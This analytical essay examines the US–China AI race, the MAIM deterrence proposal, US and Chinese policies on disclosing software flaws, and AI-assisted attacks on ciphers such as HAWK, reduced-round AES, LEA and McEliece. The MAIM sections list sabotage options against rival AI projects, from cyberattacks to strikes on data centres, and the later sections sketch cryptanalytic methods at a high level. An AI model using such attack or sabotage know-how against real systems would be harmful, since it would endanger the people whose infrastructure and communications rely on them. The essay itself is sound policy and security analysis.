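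In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, each country does better by building, even if it trusts the other to hold back. But if they face the same choice every year, each can hold back for as long as the other does and punish cheating by building. This works only if neither can win outright before the other responds. Aschenbrenner fears that a few months' lead could be decisive, which would end the game after one round. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the race has no finish line, because AI develops continuously and competitors can copy it.

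Officials in the same government may rank the race's possible outcomes differently. An NSA analyst who reads foreign messages might think it best if only the United States had a method for breaking encryption. A bank regulator might prefer that nobody had it, since American banks would still be using the broken encryption and someone could steal the method.

The table also treats each country as a single player. In a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. He thinks only money and physical limits hold either back. An American company may build a better flaw-finding model because an American competitor is building one, regardless of what China does. If both governments wanted to avoid building such models, they would first have to restrain their own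 companies.

The two countries might also misjudge each other's aims. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through factories, hospitals and government offices. They are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at a wide variety of tasks. If that is right, American officials who treat every Chinese data centre as a bid for supremacy could start the race they fear. Brookings is less reassuring about hacking, adding that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence.

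### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some people expect rivals to stop each other by sabotage. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which describes a stand-off called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Wang was a surprising co-author because he had also placed an advertisement declaring that America must win the AI war, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts.

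The argument begins with one country, say the United States, getting close to superintelligence. Chinese officials can foresee that the Americans will either lose control of it or keep control and become overwhelmingly powerful. Either outcome would threaten China's survival, so China sabotages the project before it is finished. American leaders can foresee this too, and they have no reason to seek a monopoly if trying would only bring an attack. The same applies to China. In a passage quoted in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that states "will act to disable threatening AI projects" and will not wait for a rival to use superintelligence against them.

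The sabotage they have in mind ranges from hidden cyberattacks that spoil a model's training to missile strikes on data centres. Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives a longer list, partly his own, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). It escalates from cyberattacks to deniable acts, such as hiring criminals to cut a data centre's cables, then to assassinations of leading researchers, missile strikes and small nuclear strikes. The most extreme act is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across much of the country.

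MAIM can keep the peace only if each side knows roughly what the other is building and can damage it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want governments to say in advance how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They propose building data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. Finally, they want a way to tell a bid for superintelligence from ordinary commercial work, which would probably require some form of inspection.

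IAPS researchers have been among the main critics. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI deterrence is unlike nuclear deterrence. They think the race could lead to confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, partly because the rules of engagement are much less clear.

A nuclear strike is a single event that everyone would recognise, but AI improves gradually, so the United States could keep adding computers without ever giving China an obvious moment to act. Supporters of MAIM can reply that vague threats also deter. Delaney gives the example of NATO, which has no clear threshold for shooting down a Russian aircraft. Russia would still probably be more aggressive if it expected no response. China could also start with small attacks, which would show the Americans what it would not tolerate.

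Critics also doubt that sabotage would work for long, because the Americans could move their computers underground or spread a model's training over many sites. Hendrycks and his colleague Khoja answer in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that data centres are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily. They also say that security at most laboratories is remarkably lax. That is a fair description today, but a government that took the threat seriously would start hardening its sites at once.

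China might fear nuclear war, or expect to copy American models quickly enough to stay close, and so decide not to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think its motives for attacking would be strong enough anyway, because a country with sole access to superintelligence might develop "superweapons" and even undermine nuclear deterrence. Delaney adds that copying a model may not be enough if China has too few computers to run it.

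Delaney gives rough odds for each step of the argument. He puts the chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave China almost powerless at 70 percent. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 percent. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show why relying on MAIM is risky, since every step can be more likely than not while the whole sequence remains unlikely.

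Supporters of MAIM face a difficult choice about how well to secure laboratories. Delaney points out that they should not give laboratories the highest level of protection, so that rivals can see what is happening inside and can disable a project by hacking it instead of bombing it. Harris and Harris want the opposite, because if China can watch a laboratory, it can also steal from it. An AI that finds flaws makes the choice harder, because it would be excellent for both sabotaging a rival's data centre and protecting one's own. If it protected data centres better than it sabotaged them, missiles would be the remaining way to stop a rival's project.

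MAIM is also poorly suited to codebreaking. Destroying a data centre can delay a project that still needs it, but once an AI has found a fast way to solve the elliptic-curve problem, its owner can write the method down and run it elsewhere. China would have to attack before the discovery, and it might have no warning, since the computers doing the mathematics could look like any others.

### Preparing to stop China

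Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, considers what the United States should do if China is ahead. In *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, he assumes that AGI is near or already exists, without predicting that it will arrive, and asks what each government would do. He considers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one alone has it, and both have it.

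He recommends that officials use a planning exercise to work out when and how they might try to halt a Chinese AGI project, and that they prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. He also recommends less confrontational steps, including diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI and better ways to track how close anyone is to building it.

TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes on the options. He suggests sabotaging the leading country's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and thinks that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He leaves missiles and bombs until last, as "the most dangerous" option and the most likely to escalate. The headline makes him sound keener on bombing than he is. But TechRadar notes that Iran has already hit Amazon's data centres with missiles, so the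 idea of bombing them is no longer fanciful.

TechRadar also asks whether China would be justified in bombing American data centres for the same reasons. By Stokes's logic, China would have as good a motive, and MAIM predicts that it would at least be tempted. A Chinese officer who heard about an American planning exercise would have to consider that it was preparation for an attack, even if American officials saw it as ordinary prudence. This is the security dilemma again, and it begins well before anyone has built a target worth attacking.

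Stokes himself weakens the case for a strike by arguing that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant. The country would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, which might not work. If he is right, a rival that learned of the breakthrough might still have time to respond without starting a war.

### Whether the danger is the race or its result

The papers from Perry World House and RAND disagree about the source of the danger. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, blames the race because he thinks people who are afraid of losing skip precautions. He writes that companies used to hold finished models back for months but now often give outside testers only days or weeks. He also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy under which it might relax its safeguards if competitors did.

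This is reasonable evidence that competition affects safety, although Brundage accepts that companies have also become better at testing. It is weaker evidence about the race with China, because American companies were mostly trying to beat one another and would still be doing so if China had no AI industry.

Brundage also worries about what he calls a flash war, in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other so quickly that they do serious damage before anyone can intervene. He also fears a pre-emptive war, in which a government attacks because it thinks its rival is close to having an unstoppable cyber weapon or a way to neutralise its nuclear forces. During the Cold War, governments had years to develop hotlines and habits of restraint. He thinks AI could change the balance within weeks or months, so an unsure government might feel that waiting was too dangerous.

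Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks a faster race could be safer. She sees the long period before AGI arrives as the most dangerous, when governments can't tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar doubts about each other between 1945 and 1962, and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps argues that quicker progress would shorten the wait for AGI, and that AGI could then help leaders predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

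Kreps's argument depends on each government being able to see roughly how well the other's AI performs and how much computing power it uses. She admits that a country hoping for a temporary edge may prefer secrecy. That exception covers nearly all codebreaking, because a break is most useful while it stays secret. Racing faster would lead to a break sooner but would not make it easier for the other government to detect. Brundage is therefore more persuasive than Kreps about this race.

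Fearon thinks both the hopes and the fears about the outcome of the race are exaggerated. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. That is why North Korea, with about 7 percent as many people as the United States, is quite safe from invasion. To change this, an AI would have to find and disable almost every submarine, mobile launcher and bomber at once, in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The other side could add decoys or hide bombs in the attacker's own country. Fearon concludes that getting AGI first would not bring a sudden military advantage large enough to justify an all-out race or a pre-emptive attack.

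He takes hacking more seriously. A country that could clear intruders out of its own networks while disabling its enemy's military communications might have a large advantage in a conventional war, at least for a while. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. If both countries had penetrated each other's systems, he thinks this might make war slightly less likely, since neither could be confident that a complicated attack would go to plan. That is plausible when a government is deciding in calm times whether to start a war. In a crisis, though, a government that expected its weapons to be disabled soon might be tempted to use them while they still worked.

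Past cyberattacks have done less damage than people feared. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* considers hacking the area where AGI could most plausibly outperform people, but notes that no cyberattack has ever disabled a whole society, even during the war in Ukraine. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that the damage has been limited because attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations, get around secrecy rules that divide up information, and bring together enough experts. AI could plausibly reduce the shortage of experts and might make effects easier to predict, so past attacks are only a rough guide to future ones.

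A race can be dangerous even if Fearon is right about the prize. Another contributor to the volume, Karl Mueller, stresses that leaders act on what they believe. If Chinese leaders thought that an American AI could soon disarm them, they might attack to prevent it, even though it could not. Exaggerating the value of winning is therefore risky in itself. To win votes for data centres, an American politician might say that AI will bring permanent supremacy, and Chinese leaders might believe it.

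### If only one side holds back

Supporters of racing have a good reply. The United States controls only its own actions, so it can't ensure that neither country builds the capability. In both versions of the game, it scores worst if it refrains while China builds. Americans' systems would be as vulnerable as before, and a rival could read their messages. Americans would also lack the experience of building such an AI, which would help them recognise and repair the damage.

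The reply is especially strong for codebreaking, because a promise not to do it is very hard to check. A missile programme needs factories and test flights, but a search for a better factoring method might need only some mathematicians and a share of a data centre that is also used for other work. Even if Beijing or Washington sincerely meant to refrain, it would find it difficult to convince the other.

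Racing is not necessarily the best policy, and few of these critics want the United States to stop alone. Brundage wants both countries to accept common safety standards, with inspections to verify compliance and penalties for violations. In both versions of the game, the countries score twice as much if they both refrain as they do if they both build, so it is worth spending a good deal to find a way to verify compliance. If no way exists, the supporters of racing are right that building is better than being left behind, though the choice would be between scores of 4 and 2.

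The United States can also protect itself without waiting for an agreement. Frelinger and Mueller, writing for RAND, propose a strategy called AGI Rideout, in which the country would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's new weapons, so that it could survive no matter who was ahead. The strategy tries neither to win the race nor to slow it.

Making networks harder to hack is mainly defensive, but the history of missile defence suggests that it could still worry a rival. If American networks became almost impossible to hack while Chinese ones stayed weak, the United States could attack China's networks with little fear of retaliation in kind. Fixing software that both countries use would be less alarming, because it would protect Chinese networks too.

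## The case for repairing weaknesses instead of keeping them secret

According to a third position, fixing the software that both countries use is also the best way for a country to protect itself. A country that runs its banks, hospitals and power stations on computers usually has more to lose from a flaw than it can gain by exploiting one. On this view, the winner is the country that secures its systems first, even if another country discovered the flaw.

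Keeping a flaw secret protects nobody if a rival finds it too. *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2014) gives the example of Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read keys and passwords from a server's memory. It went unnoticed for two years, and then two researchers independently found it within two days of each other. Schneier concluded that the government should lean towards disclosing flaws and fixing them.

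Suppose a secret flaw brings the United States intelligence worth 10 units a year, but would do Americans 50 units of harm a year if China used it against them. Leaving aside the cost of repairs, keeping the flaw secret is worthwhile only while the chance that China has it is below 20 percent. The more a country depends on computers, the larger the possible loss and the lower that threshold.

AI raises the chance that a rival has also found a flaw that a government is keeping secret, because two laboratories with similar models can search the same code. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the US government needs to change how it decides which flaws to keep secret, because AI will discover so many of them.

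### Attacking ciphers in public

People trust a cipher more when it has survived attacks. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, therefore welcomed the theoretical attack on lattice encryption that Anthropic published in November 2026. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), he said that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, since nothing else would make us trust it more.

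Attacking an encryption algorithm helps the people who rely on it only if the attackers publish their results. If a powerful AI spends months attacking ML-KEM and its owner reports only minor progress, a bank has more reason to trust the algorithm. If the owner reports that the attack succeeded, the bank learns that it must switch. The NSA's mathematicians have presumably attacked ML-KEM too, but their silence could mean either that they failed or that they succeeded. The agency's choice of ML-KEM for its own classified networks is better evidence that the algorithm is secure.

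In July 2026 Anthropic's AI badly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme that was still a candidate for standardisation. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis". Governments and companies are already replacing RSA and elliptic curves, so AI can expose a weak candidate before anyone depends on it. If HAWK had already been in millions of devices when the weakness was found, their owners would have had to update or replace them all. Green also expects symmetric ciphers to hold up.

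Green makes two exceptions, both cases where there would be nothing to switch to. AI might undermine all the hard problems on which people have built public-key encryption, or we might live in Minicrypt, a hypothetical world where such encryption is impossible. He doesn't predict either, but he admits that too few people have studied even the older problems to rule out better attacks.

He was also writing four months before the December warning, which concerned encryption already in use. If the undisclosed discovery affects elliptic curves, as some cryptographers suspect, AI has found a weakness in the old encryption before most people have replaced it. That is much better than if the discovery had come in 2015, when NIST had no post-quantum standards to offer, but it is more worrying than the HAWK case.

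Publishing an attack can also help attackers. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told NPR he was concerned that technology might eventually exploit the weakness Anthropic had found. The cryptographers who reviewed that work recommended hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. They also recommended cryptographic agility, the ability to replace one algorithm with another quickly.

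### The "nobody but us" test

The NSA's two jobs, breaking foreign codes and protecting American ones, used to conflict less. During the Cold War, Soviet forces used Soviet cipher machines, so the agency could break those without putting American messages at risk. Ben Buchanan points out in a paper for the Hoover Institution that governments, terrorists and ordinary citizens now use the same phones, operating systems and encryption algorithms, so a weakness in one country's equipment is often present in other countries' equipment too.

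The agency's answer is a test called NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". When the NSA finds a flaw, it tries to work out whether anyone else could find it too, and it may keep it secret if it thinks not (Schneier, 2016, *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*). In The Cipher Brief's *Can You Ask a Spy Not to Spy?*, former NSA director Michael Hayden said that in the 1990s a weakness hardly counted as one if exploiting it took "eight acres of Cray supercomputers in the basement", since only the NSA had them.

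Hayden has said that the agency is not always "ethically or legally compelled" to help fix such flaws. An article summarised in the Benton Institute's *Why everyone is left less secure when the NSA doesn't help* replied that this needlessly endangers Americans' computers. The test is reasonable if the agency judges correctly, but that means judging both what foreign services can do now and what they will be able to do later.

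An American policy of the 1990s shows how such a judgement can go out of date. The government wanted exported software to use encryption weak enough for American agencies to break but strong enough to keep others out. Computers became faster, but the weak encryption remained in old code. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick browsers, including those used by Americans, into using it and then read or alter the traffic (*Is This The NSA's Secret to Cracking Secure Comms?*, The Daily Beast, 2015).

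Hayden himself now considers zero-days easy to discover. A new method of breaking a cipher could still pass the test if it needed a billion dollars' worth of computers. It would be much less likely to pass if a commercial AI had found it, because the company's staff would know the method and a competitor with a similar model might rediscover it.

### How the US government decides

Since 2010, American agencies have had a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose the weaknesses they find or keep them secret, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" is government jargon for the competing interests at stake. *Taking a Hard Look at the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (Ambastha, 2019) traces the VEP to a working group that the Bush administration set up in 2008. The public learned of the process only in 2014, after the Heartbleed bug, and its current charter dates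 from November 2017.

An agency that discovers or buys an unknown flaw reports it to an NSA-run secretariat and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. An official of the National Security Council chairs the review board that decides. The departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce have seats, as do the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. If the members can't agree, they vote.

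When US officials decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret, they consider how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw and how quickly users would install a repair. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for spying, police work and military operations. They also consider the effect on American companies and on relations with allies. If they keep a flaw secret, they are supposed to review that decision every year.

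The US government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosure the default unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw, but its exemptions matter a great deal in practice. The process excludes flaws that agencies discovered before it began and flaws that the maker already knows about. Sensitive operations and agreements with foreign partners or private sellers can also keep a flaw out of the process. In 2016 the FBI paid for a tool to open a dead gunman's iPhone, then said it had nothing to submit because it had not bought the details of the flaw.

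Healey's study *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* found that senior officials met regularly and took the preference for disclosure seriously, but it also identified important loopholes. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian thinks the government's process for deciding whether to disclose flaws favours secrecy (*Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, 2026). Outsiders can't easily settle this because the government has reported disclosing 39 flaws through the process in 2023 without reporting how many it kept.

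### A mathematical discovery by a private company

If an American AI company found a fast way to solve the elliptic-curve problem and told the NSA, it is doubtful whether the agency would have to take the discovery to the review board.

The company's involvement is probably not the obstacle. The US government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process*, a 2010 policy released with redactions in 2015, expressly covered flaws "disclosed to the USG by the private sector or foreign allies". The 2017 charter is less explicit, but it applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of a new flaw, as it would from a company's report.

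Mathematical attacks are harder to fit into the charter, which covers weaknesses in "information systems and technologies". A bug in OpenSSL is plainly such a weakness, and OpenSSL's developers can fix it. A method for solving the elliptic-curve problem is a piece of mathematics, with no manufacturer to notify. Soghoian thinks the process probably doesn't apply to such attacks. A lawyer could answer that the method exposes a weakness in every system using the curve. The charter also requires agencies to report flaws in NSA-approved cryptographic functions to the NSA, which submits them to the board. Those functions include some elliptic curves. If that rule applied, the NSA would present the case for review even though it has the most to gain from secrecy.

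The process also binds only the government. A company that made the discovery with its own money could normally publish it whatever the board decided, though one that sells to the government might agree to wait.

In December the government and the companies chose something between secrecy and disclosure. According to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), operators of classified systems were told to remove several encryption methods, but the agencies did not explain the weakness. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that he had been briefed but wrote, "No, we can't give you all the details yet," in a post quoted in WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. The charter lets officials do much the same with an ordinary flaw, by telling people how to protect themselves without revealing what is wrong.

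There is a good argument for delaying publication of an attack on a cipher. A software maker can write a repair before anyone publishes the flaw, and most customers can install it in minutes. Nobody can repair elliptic curves that way, so users have to move to a different algorithm, which takes years. Publishing a practical attack immediately would give it to criminals long before most people were safe. Anthropic's lattice attack was too impractical to pose that danger, but *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) recounts that the company still showed it to several cryptographers before publishing.

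A vague warning also has drawbacks. Soghoian complains that NIST's statement of 3 December named no algorithms, so readers could not tell whether RSA, elliptic curves or something else was at risk. He fears that a rushed replacement would cost more than a planned one and knock important systems offline. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weakness. There is no public evidence that it did, but if it did, an earlier warning would have given everyone more time.

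### China's reporting rules

China has settled the same conflict differently. Rules issued in July 2021 and effective that September require companies doing business there to report software flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. According to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), researchers may not publish a flaw before a repair exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and they may not publish code that shows how to exploit it. When Alibaba's cloud business failed to report a serious flaw in the widely used software Log4j, regulators suspended a partnership with the company.

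The ministry must share the reports with the police ministry and the national computer emergency team. That team runs a database whose partners include a contractor that works for the army and a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (November 2022) stated that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government.

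The evidence that China withholds software flaws so its hackers can use them is good but mostly indirect. In 2017 analysts found that the security ministry's vulnerability database was slow to publish the most serious flaws, probably so that the ministry's hackers could use them first. Microsoft later noticed Chinese groups using more zero-days and called the 2021 rules a "likely" cause, but Cary and Del Rosso caution that this was based on less than a year of data. They also found that the emergency team's database published only ten flaws in industrial control systems in 2022, compared with a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020, although people were probably still finding such flaws.

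By 2023, 151 companies had also joined a programme that required them to send flaws to the security ministry. Cary and Del Rosso calculated from the membership rules that these companies must together employ at least 1,190 researchers and supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, including 141 critical ones. Nobody outside the programme has counted how many flaws the companies actually send.

Some of this may help China defend itself. If security companies can see the reports, they can watch for attacks on a flaw before the product's maker has fixed it. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that the companies have this access.

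China's reporting rules pose a problem for Americans who favour disclosure. If the NSA tells an American manufacturer about a flaw and the manufacturer does business in China, the Chinese government may receive a report two days later. In 2018 and 2019 companies took about nine days on average to repair a reported flaw, so Chinese hackers could have roughly a week to use it, and longer against customers who were slow to install the repair. Despite this drawback, the repair also ends any secret use that China was already making of the flaw. Replacing a broken cipher would take years, which is another reason to withhold the details while people replace it.

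### One cipher or two

Both countries rely heavily on the same 256-bit elliptic curves because they use many of the same browsers and software libraries. Keeping a method of breaking those curves secret would therefore leave American banks exposed along with Chinese ones. In the earlier example, with 10 to gain and 50 to lose, the expected loss from secrecy exceeds the gain once the chance that China has the method passes 20 percent. China could get the method from its mathematicians, its AI or its spies.

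An American agency could quietly move classified networks to new encryption, but it could hardly do the same for every bank and hospital. Those institutions need public standards and commercial products, which Chinese engineers can use too. The argument for repairing a shared cipher is therefore strong, and it becomes stronger each time another laboratory gets a capable model.

China also has national algorithms. SM4 is a symmetric cipher used like AES, and SM2 provides public-key encryption and signatures. Chinese regulators encourage or require government bodies and important industries to use them, but few American organisations do, apart from companies that operate in China. If an AI found a weakness peculiar to SM4, China could do little to Americans with it. The possible loss might therefore be 5 instead of 50, and keeping the secret would be worthwhile even if China were certain to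 find the weakness. When it did, Chinese officials would replace the cipher and the intelligence would stop, but American banks would be no worse off.

But Chinese and American algorithms can rest on the same mathematics. SM2 uses a 256-bit elliptic curve that China chose itself. A flaw specific to that curve would affect only China, but a general method for solving the elliptic-curve problem would break the American curves too. An agency would therefore have to know why an attack on SM2 worked before deciding that Americans were safe from it. The same will be true of post-quantum algorithms. In February 2025 a Chinese institute invited proposals for national post-quantum standards, and if China chooses a lattice-based algorithm, a broad attack on lattices would also endanger ML-KEM.

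### What disclosure would give up

Intelligence officials reply that keeping flaws secret also prevents harm. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes Rob Joyce, who ran the White House's cybersecurity policy when it published the 2017 charter, defending the practice of keeping some flaws for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". Reading a rival's messages might reveal a planned attack in time to stop it, or show that an alarming exercise is only an exercise, which could prevent a war that neither side wants. A single warning that saved a city would be worth more than many repaired browsers. Supporters also argue that as strong encryption spreads, governments increasingly need flaws to reach their targets at all (Fortune, 2016).

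The public can't check how often this happens, because agencies rarely describe the attacks they prevent. Officials have reason to overstate the benefit, but critics would be wrong to treat it as zero.

An agency may lose less than it seems by giving up one software flaw. In a 2016 comment that Schneier quotes, Joyce, who then ran the NSA's hacking unit, said that governments do not often need zero-days. He said that with "persistence and focus" they can get into most large corporate networks through easier routes, such as a careless employee. By the same reasoning, repairing one flaw doesn't make a network safe.

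A broken cipher is harder to replace with hacking, because an agency has to reach each target and risks discovery every time. But an agency that disclosed a break could still read the traffic it had already recorded, as well as new messages from anyone who was slow to change ciphers. It would lose the future messages of those who changed quickly, probably including careful militaries and intelligence services.

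## Whether AI can break the mathematics of encryption

An agency has to choose whether to disclose a broken cipher or keep it secret only when somebody is able to break one. By early December 2026, nobody had publicly shown an AI recovering real keys or messages by solving the mathematics of any widely used encryption. But since July AI systems had helped weaken several less common schemes, and US officials said AI companies had told them of another discovery, which they would not describe.

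### HAWK

HAWK is a lattice-based digital signature scheme that its designers entered in a NIST competition for additional post-quantum signatures. NIST advanced nine candidates to the third round in May 2026, and according to The Hacker News (2026), HAWK was the only one based on lattices.

A HAWK public key and its private key describe the same lattice. The public key is enough to check signatures, but making them requires the private key's neater description. To forge signatures, an attacker must derive a neat description from the public one, and the work grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a much faster way to do this, which the company's researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview and announced on 28 July.

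The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattices that lets an attacker solve a much smaller problem, much as someone studying a mirrored pattern needs to look at only half of it. People had already pointed to this weak spot. In 2025, van Gent and Pulles proved that the right kind of symmetry would have this effect, but they knew of none that worked for HAWK. NIST had also asked cryptographers to look harder at that part of the design.

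HAWK-512 is the smaller of the two versions proposed for real use. The number of operations needed to recover its key fell from 2^150 to at most 2^108, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), a security consultant's analysis. At 2^108, a machine doing a billion billion operations a second would still need about ten million years. An estimate based on the HAWK designers' rules of thumb is nearer 2^81, about the level that NIST no longer considers sufficient. Anthropic's researchers did not try to carry out the attack on HAWK-512.

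They did carry out the attack on HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a target, and recovered working signing keys from two public keys in a few hours on one server. Anyone can run the code and check that the keys work, which makes the result easy to trust. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, and they helped to check it. Daniel Apon, another cryptographer, confirmed it independently within hours of publication. Anthropic spent roughly $100,000 running the model.

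Hengyi Luo posted a second attack on HAWK, which he said GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, had produced with little human guidance. It uses a different mathematical approach and is weaker. Against HAWK-512, it requires a search in 385 dimensions, compared with 257 for Anthropic's attack. But it suggests that more than one laboratory's AI can find such attacks.

HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition on 29 July, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. Doubling the size of its keys would probably have repaired it, but small keys were one of its main attractions. No standard or product in use depended on it.

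### Seven of the ten rounds of AES

Anthropic's other main result in July was about AES. The 128-bit version encrypts 16 bytes at a time by putting them through ten rounds. In a typical round, the cipher swaps each byte for another from a fixed table, rearranges and mixes the bytes, and adds in part of the key. After a couple of rounds, an observer can still trace how a change in the input alters the output, but each further round makes this harder.

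Nobody has a useful attack on all ten rounds, so cryptographers attack shortened versions to measure the safety margin. The best attack of this kind reached seven rounds in 2013. The new one also reaches seven, so the margin is still three rounds.

Mythos Preview improved the 2013 method, in which an attacker guesses part of the key and looks for a pattern that appears only if the guess is right. At one stage, the attacker had to guess nine bytes. The model found a pattern that one of those bytes does not affect, so the attacker guesses only eight and has 256 times fewer possibilities to try. Together with some further shortcuts, this reduces the running time from 2^99 operations to about 2^90.

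The attack is 200 to 800 times faster, as claimed, but it needs an impractical amount of data. The attacker must choose about 2^105 messages and get the target to encrypt them. That is about 130,000 times as many as the 2011 attack on full AES needs, and the world's computers could not store even that smaller number. A version that balances running time against data improves on the 2013 result only about sixfold, and neither version requires anyone to change how they use AES.

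Nobody can run this attack, so checking it was much harder than checking the attack on HAWK. The model developed the method in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. Green writes on Cryptography Engineering that verification is now the bottleneck, since models are even better at producing results that only look real than at producing real ones. A government whose AI produced an apparent break might therefore not know for weeks whether it was real, and a rival that heard about it would know even less.

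### Less-studied ciphers and McEliece

Obscure ciphers resisted attack less well than AES. LEA, a South Korean cipher for small devices, is also an international standard. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could recover the key of a version with 13 of LEA's 24 rounds in under an hour on a desktop computer. The attack needs fewer than 2^30 messages, which would fit on a memory stick, while the best published attack had needed 2^98 pairs of messages. The complete cipher remains unbroken. Anthropic had not yet released a full paper on the attack.

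AI has also broken at least one complete design. Two Claude models independently found a way to recover the full 128-bit key of SpoC, an encryption scheme, after two queries to a system using it. Another model found a mistake in the security proof of KINDI, a scheme for agreeing on keys, and turned it into a working attack. Both attacks were practical and worked against the schemes at full strength, but neither scheme became a deployed standard.

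The consultant who analysed the July results thinks the danger lies in ciphers that few experts have examined, such as proprietary ones in industrial equipment and weapons. If an attempt costs $100,000, a state can afford thousands. This is plausible, and such ciphers may give a government its first practical gains from AI codebreaking. But an AI can't analyse a cipher without a description of how it works, so if the design is secret, somebody would first have to steal the specification or take a device apart.

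McEliece, by contrast, is the oldest post-quantum encryption scheme, and cryptographers have studied it for nearly fifty years. It relies on error-correcting codes, which add extra information to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. The sender deliberately damages the message, and the receiver can repair it because she knows a hidden pattern in a code that looks random to everyone else.

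In August 2026 researchers published an attack on McEliece and acknowledged that AI had helped with their proof. According to AI Frontiers, their preliminary estimates suggest that finding a key would take less computation than NIST's security thresholds require. That would be a more impressive result than the one on HAWK, because so many people had already tried to break McEliece. It is unclear how much the AI contributed, since helping with a proof could mean supplying the central idea or tidying up the algebra. The practical effect is small because NIST chose a different code-based scheme in 2025, after McEliece had reached the final round of its competition. However, some VPN software has used McEliece alongside a lattice scheme.

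### Anthropic's four lattice papers

In late November, rumours spread that an AI company had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traces them partly to a comment by Scott Aaronson, later struck out. He said he had heard "many, many rumors" but did not know how much to believe them. Elon Musk then replied to a similar post that he had heard the same from a few people.

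One of the four papers Anthropic published on 30 November describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US post-quantum standards. An internal research version of Claude found the attack. The other three papers support the security of lattice encryption, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. None of the four papers concerns RSA.

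The attack works only on structured lattices. Lattice encryption uses a large table of coefficients for its slightly inaccurate equations. In ML-KEM, the table is made up of blocks with 256 rows and 256 columns, and each row is a shifted copy of the one above, apart from a change of sign. Only 256 numbers are therefore needed to describe a block of 65,536. This structure makes ML-KEM fast and keeps its keys small. Its shortest public key is 800 bytes, compared with about 9,600 for FrodoKEM, a well-known scheme without this structure.

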